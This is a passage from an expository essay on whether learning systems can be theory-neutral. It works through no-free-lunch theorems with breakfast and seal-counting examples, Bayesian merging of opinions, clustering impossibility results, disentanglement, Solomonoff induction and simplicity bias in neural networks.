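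Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the point with oatmeal. Suppose a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind may be tasty or not, so there are 2⁸, or 256, ways of labelling all eight. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Each tasting rules out half of the remaining labellings, so four are left after six tastings. In one of them both untried kinds are tasty, in another neither is, and in the other two only one is.

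Each untried bowl is therefore tasty in two of the four labellings and bad in the other two. A program with no preference among labellings has no basis for a prediction, even though all six bowls so far were bad. A seventh tasting would leave two labellings, which disagree about the eighth bowl. The program can be sure of the answer only after seeing all eight, when there is nothing left to predict.

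*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the argument in general form. If there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, there are *kⁿ* functions from one to the other. Data on some of the inputs rule out many of these functions, but for any new input, the remaining functions are divided equally among the *k* outputs. A Bayesian who tries to avoid bias by giving every function the same prior probability would therefore give each output for a new input a probability of 1/*k*, both before and after seeing the data. Frequentists don't use priors, but they have to choose hypotheses to test one after another, and that choice introduces bias.

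The toy seal counter could make predictions because it was biased. Its rule had to be a straight line on the graph of length against darkness, so a few thousand labelled smudges were enough to determine its answer for almost every other smudge.

### Every rule for predicting breakfast

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a second oatmeal example that is small enough to work through completely. Each morning for three days, somebody guesses before breakfast whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule consists of one guess for the first morning, one for each of the two possible pasts on the second, and one for each of the four possible pasts on the third. That is seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible rules.

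For any of the 128 rules, each of the eight patterns of right and wrong guesses matches exactly one history. If the pattern is right, wrong, right, the rule's first guess was right, so we know the first breakfast. This determines the rule's second guess, which was wrong, so the second breakfast was the opposite. The third breakfast follows in the same way. Every rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. That is 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, which is what someone tossing a coin could expect.

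This includes rules that seem sensible and others that seem perverse. "Same as yesterday" predicts that the oatmeal will stay as it was, while "opposite of yesterday" predicts that it will change. If both predict "tasty" on the first morning, they make these mistakes.

| History | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
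| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| **All eight** | **12 of 24** | **12 of 24** |

Now suppose the cook never alternates strictly between good and bad oatmeal, which rules out TNT and NTN. "Same as yesterday" did badly in those two histories, and without them it makes only 7 mistakes in 18 predictions (39%). "Opposite of yesterday" did well in them and now makes 11 (61%). If the cook instead never served the same quality three days running, TTT and NNN would drop out and the two scores would swap. So anyone who prefers "same as yesterday" is relying on a belief about cooks that they held before the first breakfast.

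### The no-free-lunch theorems

The breakfast result is a small example of a more general one. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proved in essence that a learner's good performance in some situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a family of similar results. People now call them no-free-lunch theorems, a name Wolpert credited to the computer scientist David Haussler.

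A standard version concerns programs that sort cases into two groups. A learning situation consists of how often each case turns up and, for each case, the probability that it belongs to one group or the other. A learning algorithm *A* receives a sample *S* of labelled cases and picks a rule, *A*(*S*). Let *L* be the share of mistakes that this rule makes on cases outside the sample. Then, for every *A* and every size of sample that leaves some cases unseen,

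average of *L*(*A*(*S*)) = 1/2,

where the average runs over all samples and over all learning situations, with equal weight for every way of labelling the cases. However clever the algorithm is, by this measure it does no better than guessing.

The theorem leaves out cases in the sample because a program could get those right by memorising them. It also depends on how one counts mistakes. If a program has to guess a number that may be 0, 1 or 2, and the penalty is the square of its error, the average penalty is 2/3 for always guessing 1 and 5/3 for always guessing 0. Wolpert calls such exceptions "free lunches". But a program can get this one without looking at the data, by always guessing the middle value, so it doesn't help to explain learning.

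Wolpert applied the theorem to cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learning algorithms. Researchers hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part they held back. An "anti-cross-validator" would keep the one that does worst. Both procedures are rules for drawing conclusions from data, so the theorem implies that they do equally well on average over all situations.

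In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) extends the argument to scientists. He treats the possible set-ups of an experiment as the cases, the results as the labels, and a universe as whatever determines which set-up gives which result. If one scientist predicts new experiments better than another in some universes, the other does better in the rest. Both kinds of universe may have produced the same data so far, in which case the scientists can't tell from past experiments which kind they live in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this covers everything scientists do, because the theorems are about fixed rules for drawing conclusions from data, and human reasoning may not follow such a rule.

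### Is the average fair?

Critics soon objected to giving all situations equal weight. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's theorem but argued that such an average matters only in a uniformly random universe, where nobody could learn anything. The past contains no information about the future in such a universe, so it is not surprising that all learners do equally badly. For example, if every history of 1,001 breakfasts is equally likely, a person who has had a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row should still think the next one has only a one-half probability of being tasty.

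Giving everything equal weight isn't neutral either, because the result depends on what one counts. After two tasty breakfasts, someone who gives equal weight to the eight three-day histories must think the third is as likely to be bad as good. Someone else might give equal weight to the four possible *numbers* of tasty breakfasts, from none to three. Three tasty breakfasts can happen in only one way, so TTT gets a probability of 1/4. Two can happen in three ways, so TTN gets a third of 1/4, or 1/12. After two tasty breakfasts only these two histories are possible, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of a third. Both people used equal weights, but only the second learns from experience. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, argues that people who weight all histories equally are strongly biased, since they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

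Wolpert replied that the real world may well favour some situations over others, but that this alone is no reason to prefer any particular algorithm. He shows that a learner's expected performance is its performance in each possible situation, multiplied by the probability of that situation and added up over all of them. In the breakfast example, the columns of the table give each rule's performance, and dropping two histories sets their probabilities to zero. Dropping the alternating histories favoured "same as yesterday", and dropping the steady ones favoured its rival, so knowing only that some histories are likelier than others would not tell anyone which rule to use.

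In 1996 Wolpert went further and claimed that equal weights describe the average case. He argued that, over all possible ways of weighting the situations, any algorithm loses to another as often as it beats it, so users must show that the true weights suit their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the same problem returns, because averaging over all weightings requires choosing how much weight to give each one. They also see no clear meaning in a probability that the universe presents one learning situation rather than another, and think Wolpert should have had to justify the equal weights.

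Wolpert's 2020 chapter is more careful. He describes the uniform average as a mathematical tool and says nobody should read the theorems as recommending it as a belief about the world. On that reading, his point about the missing justification still holds, but the claim that all algorithms are equivalent is true only under the uniform average or others with a similar symmetry.

In the neighbouring field of optimisation, mathematicians know exactly when all algorithms perform equally well. Optimisation algorithms search for the input that gives the best value of some function, such as the cheapest design for a bridge. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all such algorithms do equally well over a set of equally likely functions only if the set stays the same after any shuffling of inputs. If such a set contained the heights of a landscape,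 it would also have to contain every random rearrangement of those heights, including some with mountain tops next to sea floors. Such sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and the problems people want to solve are unlikely to form one. Exact equality between algorithms is therefore rare, though this doesn't show which algorithm is better on a given set of problems.

### Results that need no average

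A weaker claim holds despite all these objections. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call a learner data-only if it is a fixed rule for drawing conclusions from data. They say that for every data-only learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only learner does well. This holds regardless of how likely the situation is.

A textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proves that if a learner sees no more than half of the possible cases, there is always some situation in which it can expect to get at least a quarter of all cases wrong, while another learner gets none wrong. Suppose all cases are equally common. At least half of them are unseen, and averaged over every possible labelling, the learner gets half of those wrong, which is at least a quarter of the total. Some labelling must therefore lead to an expected error of at least a quarter. A learner that always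 gives that labelling, whatever the data, would make no mistakes on it. The proof uses the average without assuming that the labellings are equally likely.

Belot's argument in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) uses no averages. His learners see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before it appears. A learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and so fails wherever the original succeeds. For every learner there is also a better one. Given a sequence on which the old learner fails, a new learner can copy the old one until it makes a mistake, then predict the digits of that sequence until it makes another, and keep switching after each mistake. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes, so will the new learner. It therefore succeeds wherever the old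 one did and on at least one more sequence. The new learner can be improved on in the same way, so no learner is best.

Belot also compares how many sequences a learner succeeds on with how many it fails on. Once a learner stops making mistakes, its own guesses determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is fixed by a finite string of opening digits. All the finite strings can be put in a single list, but no list can contain all the infinite sequences. In this sense, every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

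Never making another mistake may be too much to ask, so Belot also tries a standard that lets a learner keep making mistakes as long as the fraction of its guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero. Each learner then succeeds on far more sequences, but these are still rare in another sense. Imagine two players who take turns adding digits to a sequence, as many as they like at a time. If one of them wants the learner to fail, that player can add enough digits that the learner guesses wrong at each turn to make at least half of its guesses so far mistaken, whatever the opponent adds.

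None of this establishes how likely a learner is to meet a hard sequence. A physical process that follows simple laws might produce only easy ones. But order alone does not guarantee success. In the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that any computer program for predicting digits fails on the sequence whose digits are always the opposite of the program's predictions. A computer can generate that sequence by running the program and reversing each guess, so a second program could predict it perfectly.

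### Giving the learner its assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think people have drawn the wrong lesson from these theorems, because many standard methods are model-dependent rather than data-only, which means they need a hypothesis class as well as data. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, means choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples, which isn't a complete instruction until somebody specifies which rules are available. The method can be justified relative to whatever class the user supplies.

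The justification is a mathematical guarantee. If the class contains *N* rules and there are *n* examples, the chosen rule's expected error rate is at most

√(ln *N* / 2*n*)

higher than that of the best rule in the class. Suppose the designers of the toy seal counter allow 100 settings for each of *a*, *b* and *c*, which makes a million possible rules, and have 10,000 labelled smudges. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the bound is √(13.8/20,000), or about 0.026. On average, then, the chosen rule will make at most 2.6 more mistakes per hundred smudges than the best of the million. If none of the million is any good, the chosen rule won't be either.

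The guarantee doesn't depend on what seals look like or how common they are. Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the number of examples a learner needs for a given accuracy depends on the hypothesis class, not on the true distribution of cases. But the guarantee does require the examples and the later cases to come independently from the same source, so a counter trained on summer images has no guarantee for winter ones.

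A perverse method that picks the rule with the most mistakes on the examples has a matching guarantee that it will end up close to the worst rule in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to say that this method and the one that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes are equally justified. They argue that cross-validation is likewise better than its opposite because it tends towards the best of the algorithms it compares.

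This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, under which the sensible and perverse methods do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by looking at how the hypothesis class performs in Wolpert's average. If the labels are as good as random, then with enough examples even the best and worst rules in the class will probably both be wrong about half the time. The sensible method still gets close to the best rule and the perverse method close to the worst, but there is almost no difference between those rules. With enough examples, the perverse method can do better only if the whole class is nearly useless.

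Wolpert also objects that such guarantees are "backwards". They hold the world fixed and average over samples it might have produced, whereas a scientist has a single sample and doesn't know the world. He is right that nobody can turn the guarantee into a probability about the actual world without a prior. But this is an old disagreement between Bayesians and other statisticians, and it doesn't make the guarantee false.

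The users still need a reason to believe that their hypothesis class contains a good rule. Wolpert considers whether they could learn this from experience, by recording which algorithms did well on earlier problems. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design algorithms, and supposes that Smith's have usually won. Anyone who concludes that Smith's will keep winning is applying a learning rule to past cases, and the theorem applies to that rule too. There are as many possible universes in which Jones's algorithms start to win as ones in which Smith's keep winning.

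So Hume's problem comes back, though possibly in a milder form. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that Hume had confused two claims. Every inference from experience may need some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. To use a seal counter, an ecologist has to assume that seals will be about as long next year as they were this year, and can give biological reasons for that assumption. Those reasons rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this regress has no obvious end, but it soon leads beyond machine learning to the general question of how anyone knows anything.

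Their account fits large neural networks less well than some other learning systems. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so its hypothesis class excludes very little, and the bias must come largely from how training selects among the rules that fit the data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that this bias, which many researchers describe as a preference for simplicity, is itself a substantive assumption about which rules are good. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes a similar point about transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. It argues that transformers work well on text, images, sound and physical measurements because their biases happen to suit the problems people care about, not because they have no bias. The theorems imply that some such match exists, but they don't identify it.

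### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out neutrality in the strongest of the three senses. Any fixed procedure for predicting unseen cases from data will fail in some situations where another would have succeeded, so anyone who adopts it is assuming, knowingly or not, that the actual situation suits it. Anderson's petabytes of data don't change this unless they include every case, which would leave nothing to predict.

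Some biases are still better than others. Biases perform equally well only on averages like Wolpert's, and in the breakfast example a single fact about the cook was enough to make one rule clearly better. People can have evidence for such facts even if they can't prove them without assumptions.

The theorems also don't show that a learner's bias must be domain theory. "Same as yesterday" contains no knowledge of oats or cooking, and could be used just as well to predict rain. The assumption that nearby pixels tend to belong to the same object contains similarly little knowledge of zoology. A theorem about all possible rules can't establish how well such general assumptions will work in a particular science, or when a learner will also need some physics or biology.

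The need for assumptions also doesn't rule out neutrality between rivals, because an assumption that both sides share may be fair to both. Scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or rules with few adjustable parameters, but according to Wolpert, nobody disputes judging theories by how well they predict new data. This too works only in some possible universes. The two ecologists who disagree about where seals gather could both accept that test, and then find out from next year's images which of them was wrong.

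## Does more data remove the effect of the starting assumptions?

Two ecologists who build different assumptions into their seal counters will probably get different maps at first. If the maps grow more alike with every new batch of images, the assumptions matter only for a while, and it is less troubling that nobody can start without any. This is the strongest argument that more data can make a learning system neutral. A theorem supports it, but only under conditions that many scientific problems do not meet.

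### How evidence outweighs a prior

People who write their assumptions as a prior can update it with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *D*:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*D*).

Here P(*h*) is the prior, and P(*D* | *h*), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. P(*D*) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels in a comparison of any two. The new odds between two hypotheses are therefore the old odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods. This is why the same smudge counted as a seal under one prior and as a shadow under another.

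Suppose the ecologists want to know what share of the dark smudges near the ice edge are seals, and they fly over some of them in a helicopter to check. One has no idea what to expect and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this prior Beta(1,1). The other expects mostly shadows and chooses Beta(1,9), which has an average of 0.1. In general, Beta(*a*,*b*) gives a share θ a weight proportional to θ^(*a*−1) × (1−θ)^(*b*−1). If *s* of the *n* smudges they check are seals, the likelihood is proportional to θ^*s* × (1−θ)^(*n*−*s*). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives Beta(*a*+*s*, *b*+*n*−*s*), and its average is

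(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The prior thus works like a set of imaginary earlier checks in which *a* smudges turned out to be seals and *b* did not. If 7 of the first 10 smudges are seals, the first ecologist estimates 8/12, or 0.67, and the second 8/20, or 0.40. If 700 of 1,000 are seals, they estimate 0.700 and 0.694, because two or ten imaginary checks make little difference beside a thousand real ones.

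A more stubborn ecologist with the prior Beta(1,9999) would estimate only 0.064 after the same thousand checks, but would reach 0.693 after finding 700,000 seals in a million checks. So enough data eventually outweigh the prior, but the amount needed depends on the prior.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about what is now called the merging of opinions. Suppose two observers, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the theorem, after *n* observations their largest disagreement about the probability of any event in the rest of the sequence shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The observers can begin with very different probabilities, and the result does not depend on convenient formulas such as the Beta distribution.

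The theorem assumes that P assigns probability zero to every event to which Q assigns probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity. P then assigns probability one to the convergence. If the condition also holds in the other direction, the two observers agree beforehand on what is possible, and each is certain that they will end up agreeing.

Suppose instead that a third ecologist is certain that at most half of the smudges are seals and treats every share up to 0.5 as equally likely. After 700 seals in 1,000 checks, this person estimates 0.499. No further evidence can push the estimate past 0.5, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, which is zero for every share above that. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a stronger result by Nielsen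 and Stewart. If P thinks something is possible that Q has ruled out, P must accept some chance that the same evidence will drive them towards complete disagreement.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If all the ecologists had ruled out shares above a half, their estimates would have settled near 0.5 even though the true share was 0.7. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) similarly notes that the theorem, as usually interpreted, concerns only what an observer believes.

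The theorem does not help when people disagree about what is possible, as people on opposite sides of a scientific revolution often do. In 1851 no ether theorist gave any probability to special relativity, because nobody had thought of it. A learning system has the same limitation if its hypothesis class is small. The toy seal counter, for example, in effect gives zero probability to the rule that seals are between one and three metres long. A large neural network rules out very little, so it is a better candidate for a neutral observer, provided the data can settle the question.

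### When the data cannot settle the question

Suppose the helicopter breaks down, and the ecologists are left with a program that counts the dark smudges in each image but can't tell seals from shadows. One believes that four in five smudges are seals, and the other believes that one in five is. If the program reports 10 smudges, the first concludes that there are 8 seals and 2 shadows, and the second that there are 2 seals and 8 shadows. A million more images would let them estimate the average number of smudges precisely, but would not bring them any closer to agreeing on the split between seals and shadows. A count of 10 is equally probable on either view, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and each new image leaves the odds between the two views unchanged.

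This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which covers predictions of later observations. The two ecologists agree on those predictions, since both expect about ten smudges in the next image. They disagree about what the smudges are, but the counts are the same either way.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Here the average number of smudges is identifiable but the split is not, although the data still limit the split because there cannot be more seals than smudges. The same problem arises whenever an instrument records only the sum of a signal and a background, and a similar one arises when algorithms reconstruct images from incomplete measurements.

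The remedy is a different kind of data. Chadwick's secret test supplied it, because any flashes the assistants reported while the particles were blocked had to be background. The ecologists could likewise count smudges on ice where no seals live and subtract that count from the one at the edge. This assumes that shadows are equally common in both places, but both ecologists might accept that assumption.

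### Finding groups without labels

So far people have decided what to count and which category each item belongs to. Anderson hoped that algorithms would find the patterns themselves, as Venter's computers seemed to find new species. Clustering programs come closest to this, because they take the distances between items and sort the items into groups without anyone saying what the groups should be.

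In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg listed three demands one might reasonably make of a clustering method. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) explains them in plain words. Scale invariance means that multiplying all distances by the same number, as when switching from centimetres to millimetres, leaves the groups unchanged. Richness means that every possible grouping is the method's output for some set of distances. Consistency means that the groups stay the same if items within a group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.

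Kleinberg proved that no method can meet all three. By richness, there is a set of distances, A, for which the method puts every item in its own group, and another set, B, for which it puts them all in one group. If every distance in B is multiplied by a large enough number, each becomes greater than the corresponding distance in A. By scale invariance, the method must still put everything in one group. Starting from A and moving all the items further apart can produce the same enlarged distances. But since A had every item in its own group, consistency requires the method to keep them all separate.

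For any two of the demands, there is a method that meets both. Suppose a biologist has four skulls, 10, 11, 20 and 21 centimetres long, and joins any two that differ by no more than 2. This gives two groups, but if she records the lengths in millimetres and keeps the 2, she gets four. Joining the most similar skulls until two groups remain works in any units, but it always gives two groups, even if the skulls come from five kinds of animal. She could instead join skulls that differ by less than a third of the largest difference between any two. For skulls of 10, 11, 15 and 20 centimetres, this gives three groups. If the last skull were 40 centimetres long, it would give only two, because the larger range would put the 15-centimetre skull in the same group as the two smaller ones. The number of kinds of animal she reports therefore depends partly on which demand she gives up.

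One of the demands may be at fault. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) regard consistency as the most contentious. When the items in a group move closer together, they may form two very tight subgroups, which a consistent method has to ignore. This problem disappears if the method can report groups within groups, like the branches of a family tree. Kuroda and colleagues prove that such methods can meet suitable versions of all three demands, along with a fourth, that the order of the items makes no difference.

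The choice of method still matters despite their result. Infinitely many methods meet the demands, none of them finds every group that the others find, and some produce trees that contradict each other. Several popular methods, including average linkage and Ward's method, don't meet the demands even when modified so that they can join more than two groups at once. But Kuroda and colleagues also show that every method that meets the demands will find any groups that are far enough apart. Assumptions matter most for the unclear cases, as Brewer and Lambert found for human observers.

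### Separating hidden causes

Other learning systems try to recover the factors that produced the data. A photograph of a seal, for instance, depends on the animal's size, its position and the light. Researchers call a system's description of the data "disentangled" if a change in one of these factors changes only one part of the description. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that programs cannot learn such descriptions from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

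In the simplest case, the factors are independent and follow the bell curve. Suppose seals vary in this way in size *z*₁ and darkness *z*₂, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Define *u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *v* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same bell curve, because the seals form a round cloud on a graph, and the cloud looks the same when the axes are turned by 45 degrees. A program that describes each seal by *u* and *v* can reproduce the images as well as one that uses size and darkness, but a change in size alone changes both *u* and *v*.

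The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors, including ones whose cloud is not round. There are always infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new one depends on all the old ones, while the images stay exactly as probable as before. So no number of images can show which description is right. This resembles Goodman's "grue", because somebody who had learned to see seals in terms of *u* and *v* would define size as (*u* + *v*)/√2 and regard size as the mixture.

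Extra assumptions can make it possible to identify the factors from the data. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. A method that became standard in the 1990s can recover the voices, though not their order or loudness, as long as the signals are independent and don't follow the bell curve. It works because the voices are known to combine by addition. There is no such general result when the factors can combine in any way.

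Locatello and colleagues then tested how much the assumptions matter in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. They ran each method at six settings for how strongly it pushed the factors apart, and each setting with 50 random seeds, which fix a network's random starting values. The choice of method accounted for only 37% of the variation in how well a model separated the factors. Method and setting together accounted for 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%.

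A researcher without labels could not find the good models either. Locatello and colleagues picked settings that had done well elsewhere and compared the resulting model with one chosen at random. The selected model did at least as well 80.7% of the time when the measure and images stayed the same, 59.3% when the images changed, and 54.9% when both changed, which is little better than chance. A longer 2020 follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, adds that the measures can differ on what counts as disentangled. These experiments used toy images and 2018 methods, so newer systems may do better. If they do, the theorem implies that they gained something from their assumptions or from another kind of data.

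Locatello and colleagues suggest several other kinds, including sequences of images and data from interactions with the scene. A video could show a seal getting darker or lighter as clouds pass while staying the same size. This supports Silver and Sutton's proposal that AI agents should act in the world, since an agent that could move a lamp would learn something that no number of photographs contains. It would still need some reason to think moving the lamp had changed only the light.

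### Is there a prior that everyone should accept?

If data can't always remove the effect of a prior, perhaps there is one prior that no reasonable person could object to. Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate in 1964. He represented data as a string of 0s and 1s and gave higher probability to strings that a short computer program can produce.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains the definition in terms of coin tosses. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it a random sequence of 0s and 1s as its program. The prior probability of a string *x* is the probability that the output begins with *x*:

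ξ(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all the shortest-possible programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

A program is "shortest-possible" here if the computer needs every one of its digits to produce *x*. A 10-digit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum, and a 20-digit program adds about a millionth. Solomonoff proved that predictions from this prior converge to the true probabilities if some program could calculate them. The prior leaves out no computable pattern, so it avoids the mistake of the ecologist who ruled out shares above a half.

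But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth gives the example of a string that begins with ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, so a prior based on Python favours another 0. Someone could instead design a language in which the second pattern is a basic instruction and the first takes several lines. Solomonoff's prior therefore doesn't explain why people should expect green emeralds instead of grue ones, unless they already have a reason to prefer languages in which "green" is simple.

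Defenders reply with the invariance theorem. A program in one language will run in another if a translator comes before it, so the lengths of the shortest programs for a string in the two languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. If the translators are 1,000 binary digits long, the probabilities that the two languages assign to a string can differ by a factor of roughly 2^1000. An observation that is twice as probable on one hypothesis as on another cancels one factor of two, so a thousand such observations could make up the difference. Because the factor is finite, observers who use different languages also agree on what is possible, and by Blackwell and Dubins' theorem they can expect their predictions to merge.

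The theorem assumes that the two languages are fixed before the data grow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if the data come first, the choice of language can make any difference whatsoever. Scientists are in this second position because their record is always finite. For any finite record of green emeralds, there is a language whose prior gives a high probability to the next one being blue.

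*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the choice of language matters for short strings, but proposes to lengthen them by putting existing knowledge in front of the data. In the extreme case, this could be everything scientists know. The choice of language would then probably matter little, but a predictor that starts with all of current science could hardly count as theory-neutral.

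A second problem is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Computers can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time, but Neth argues that the approximations lose the guarantee of merging that made the prior attractive. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior gives a probability of zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then they need not merge and may even drift further apart. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would be an assumption about which patterns occur in the world. Neth concludes that supporters must choose between a prior that nobody can compute and computable approximations that need not agree.

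Sterkenburg extends the criticism by pointing out that, for any method a computer can carry out, someone can choose a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over another. He recommends finding out what a method's assumptions are and when they are appropriate.

### The preference for simple functions in neural networks

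Neural networks are the most important practical case, because their designers have not written down a prior. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in a set of images with random ones. The networks still learned to match nearly all of the labels, which shows that the hypothesis class hardly limits them. When trained on the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images, so something other than the class must have led them to a good rule.

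Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that much of a network's bias toward simple functions is present before training starts. To make the bias measurable, they used a small problem in which a network reads seven digits, each 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. There are 2⁷, or 128, possible inputs, and so 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the network's parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones.

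They then varied the strength of this preference by drawing the starting parameters from a narrower or a wider range, and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of 64 answers perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, as the no-free-lunch theorems predict. The network with the stronger preference made far fewer mistakes than the other when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

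Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra unit of complexity, so complex functions together still dominated. In the network with the stronger preference, a function's probability roughly halved with every extra unit, which cancelled the growth in the number of functions. Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that classify small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They suggest that networks succeed in so many sciences because their preference matches something deep about nature.

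This preference depends on a network's design, so networks do not all share it in the way that Fodor thought all human eyes share certain assumptions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks with random parameters. Those built with a common component, the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for any negative input, almost always computed simple functions. Networks that used sine waves instead computed much more complex ones, especially when they had many layers or large parameters. Such a network can be the better choice for some problems, such as arithmetic with remainders. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions. Its random outputs looked like static, and it was practically useless even after training.

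*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) likewise attributes the preference for simple functions to common ways of designing and initializing networks. Engineers have kept the designs that worked on the problems they cared about, so the preference partly reflects their choices.

"Simple" also means different things for a network and for a person. The parity function, which answers 1 if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1s, takes one sentence to describe. Networks have difficulty learning it when it involves many digits because, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) explains, they cannot build it up from partial patterns. Knowing all but one of the chosen digits gives no information about the answer. The paper also reports that transformers have such an extreme preference for simplicity that researchers can construct data sets, containing some errors, from which transformers fail to learn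 the right rule.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* discusses what could justify a preference for simplicity. One possible justification is that the world is simple, but that is a very strong claim. Another is that people make the data simple when they decide what to collect and how to classify it. If so, part of the match that impressed Mingard and colleagues would come from the scientists who prepared the data. A third is that simplicity is a reasonable assumption in particular fields, for reasons that specialists in each field would have to give.

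A preference for smooth, compressible functions isn't based on any theory about seals, but it can still favour one such theory over another. Suppose one ecologist thinks seals thin out gradually with distance from the ice edge, and another thinks they live in small, dense colonies with empty ice between them. If planes photograph a few widely spaced strips, a network that fills in the gaps smoothly will tend to produce the first ecologist's map. Photographs of the ice between the strips would correct the map, because they would show how many seals are there. If nobody can photograph those places, the map will keep showing a gradual decline, however many times the planes fly over the same strips.

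## How much scientific theory do learning systems need?

The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle whether a learner needs domain theory, such as what biologists know about seals, or only general assumptions, such as smoothness. Philosophers of science have argued over this for more than a decade, partly because they count different things as theory.

### What counts as theory?

Pietsch (2015), in *Aspects of Theory-Ladenness in Data-Intensive Science*, examined two common methods, classification trees and nonparametric regression. A classification tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, which the training procedure picks. From a few thousand labelled smudges, a tree could learn the rule that the toy seal counter could not, by testing whether a smudge is longer than one metre and then whether it is shorter than three. Nonparametric regression predicts a quantity from similar past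 cases, without assuming a straight line or any other particular formula.

Pietsch concluded that these methods depend on theory externally but not internally. Researchers need theory to frame the question and choose relevant measurements, since a tree that never receives the lengths of the smudges can't use length. But they don't have to guess beforehand which measurements cause what, or which formula connects them. This may be right about domain theory, but the methods still rely on assumptions about the relations they find. Predicting from similar cases works only if similar cases have similar outcomes, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

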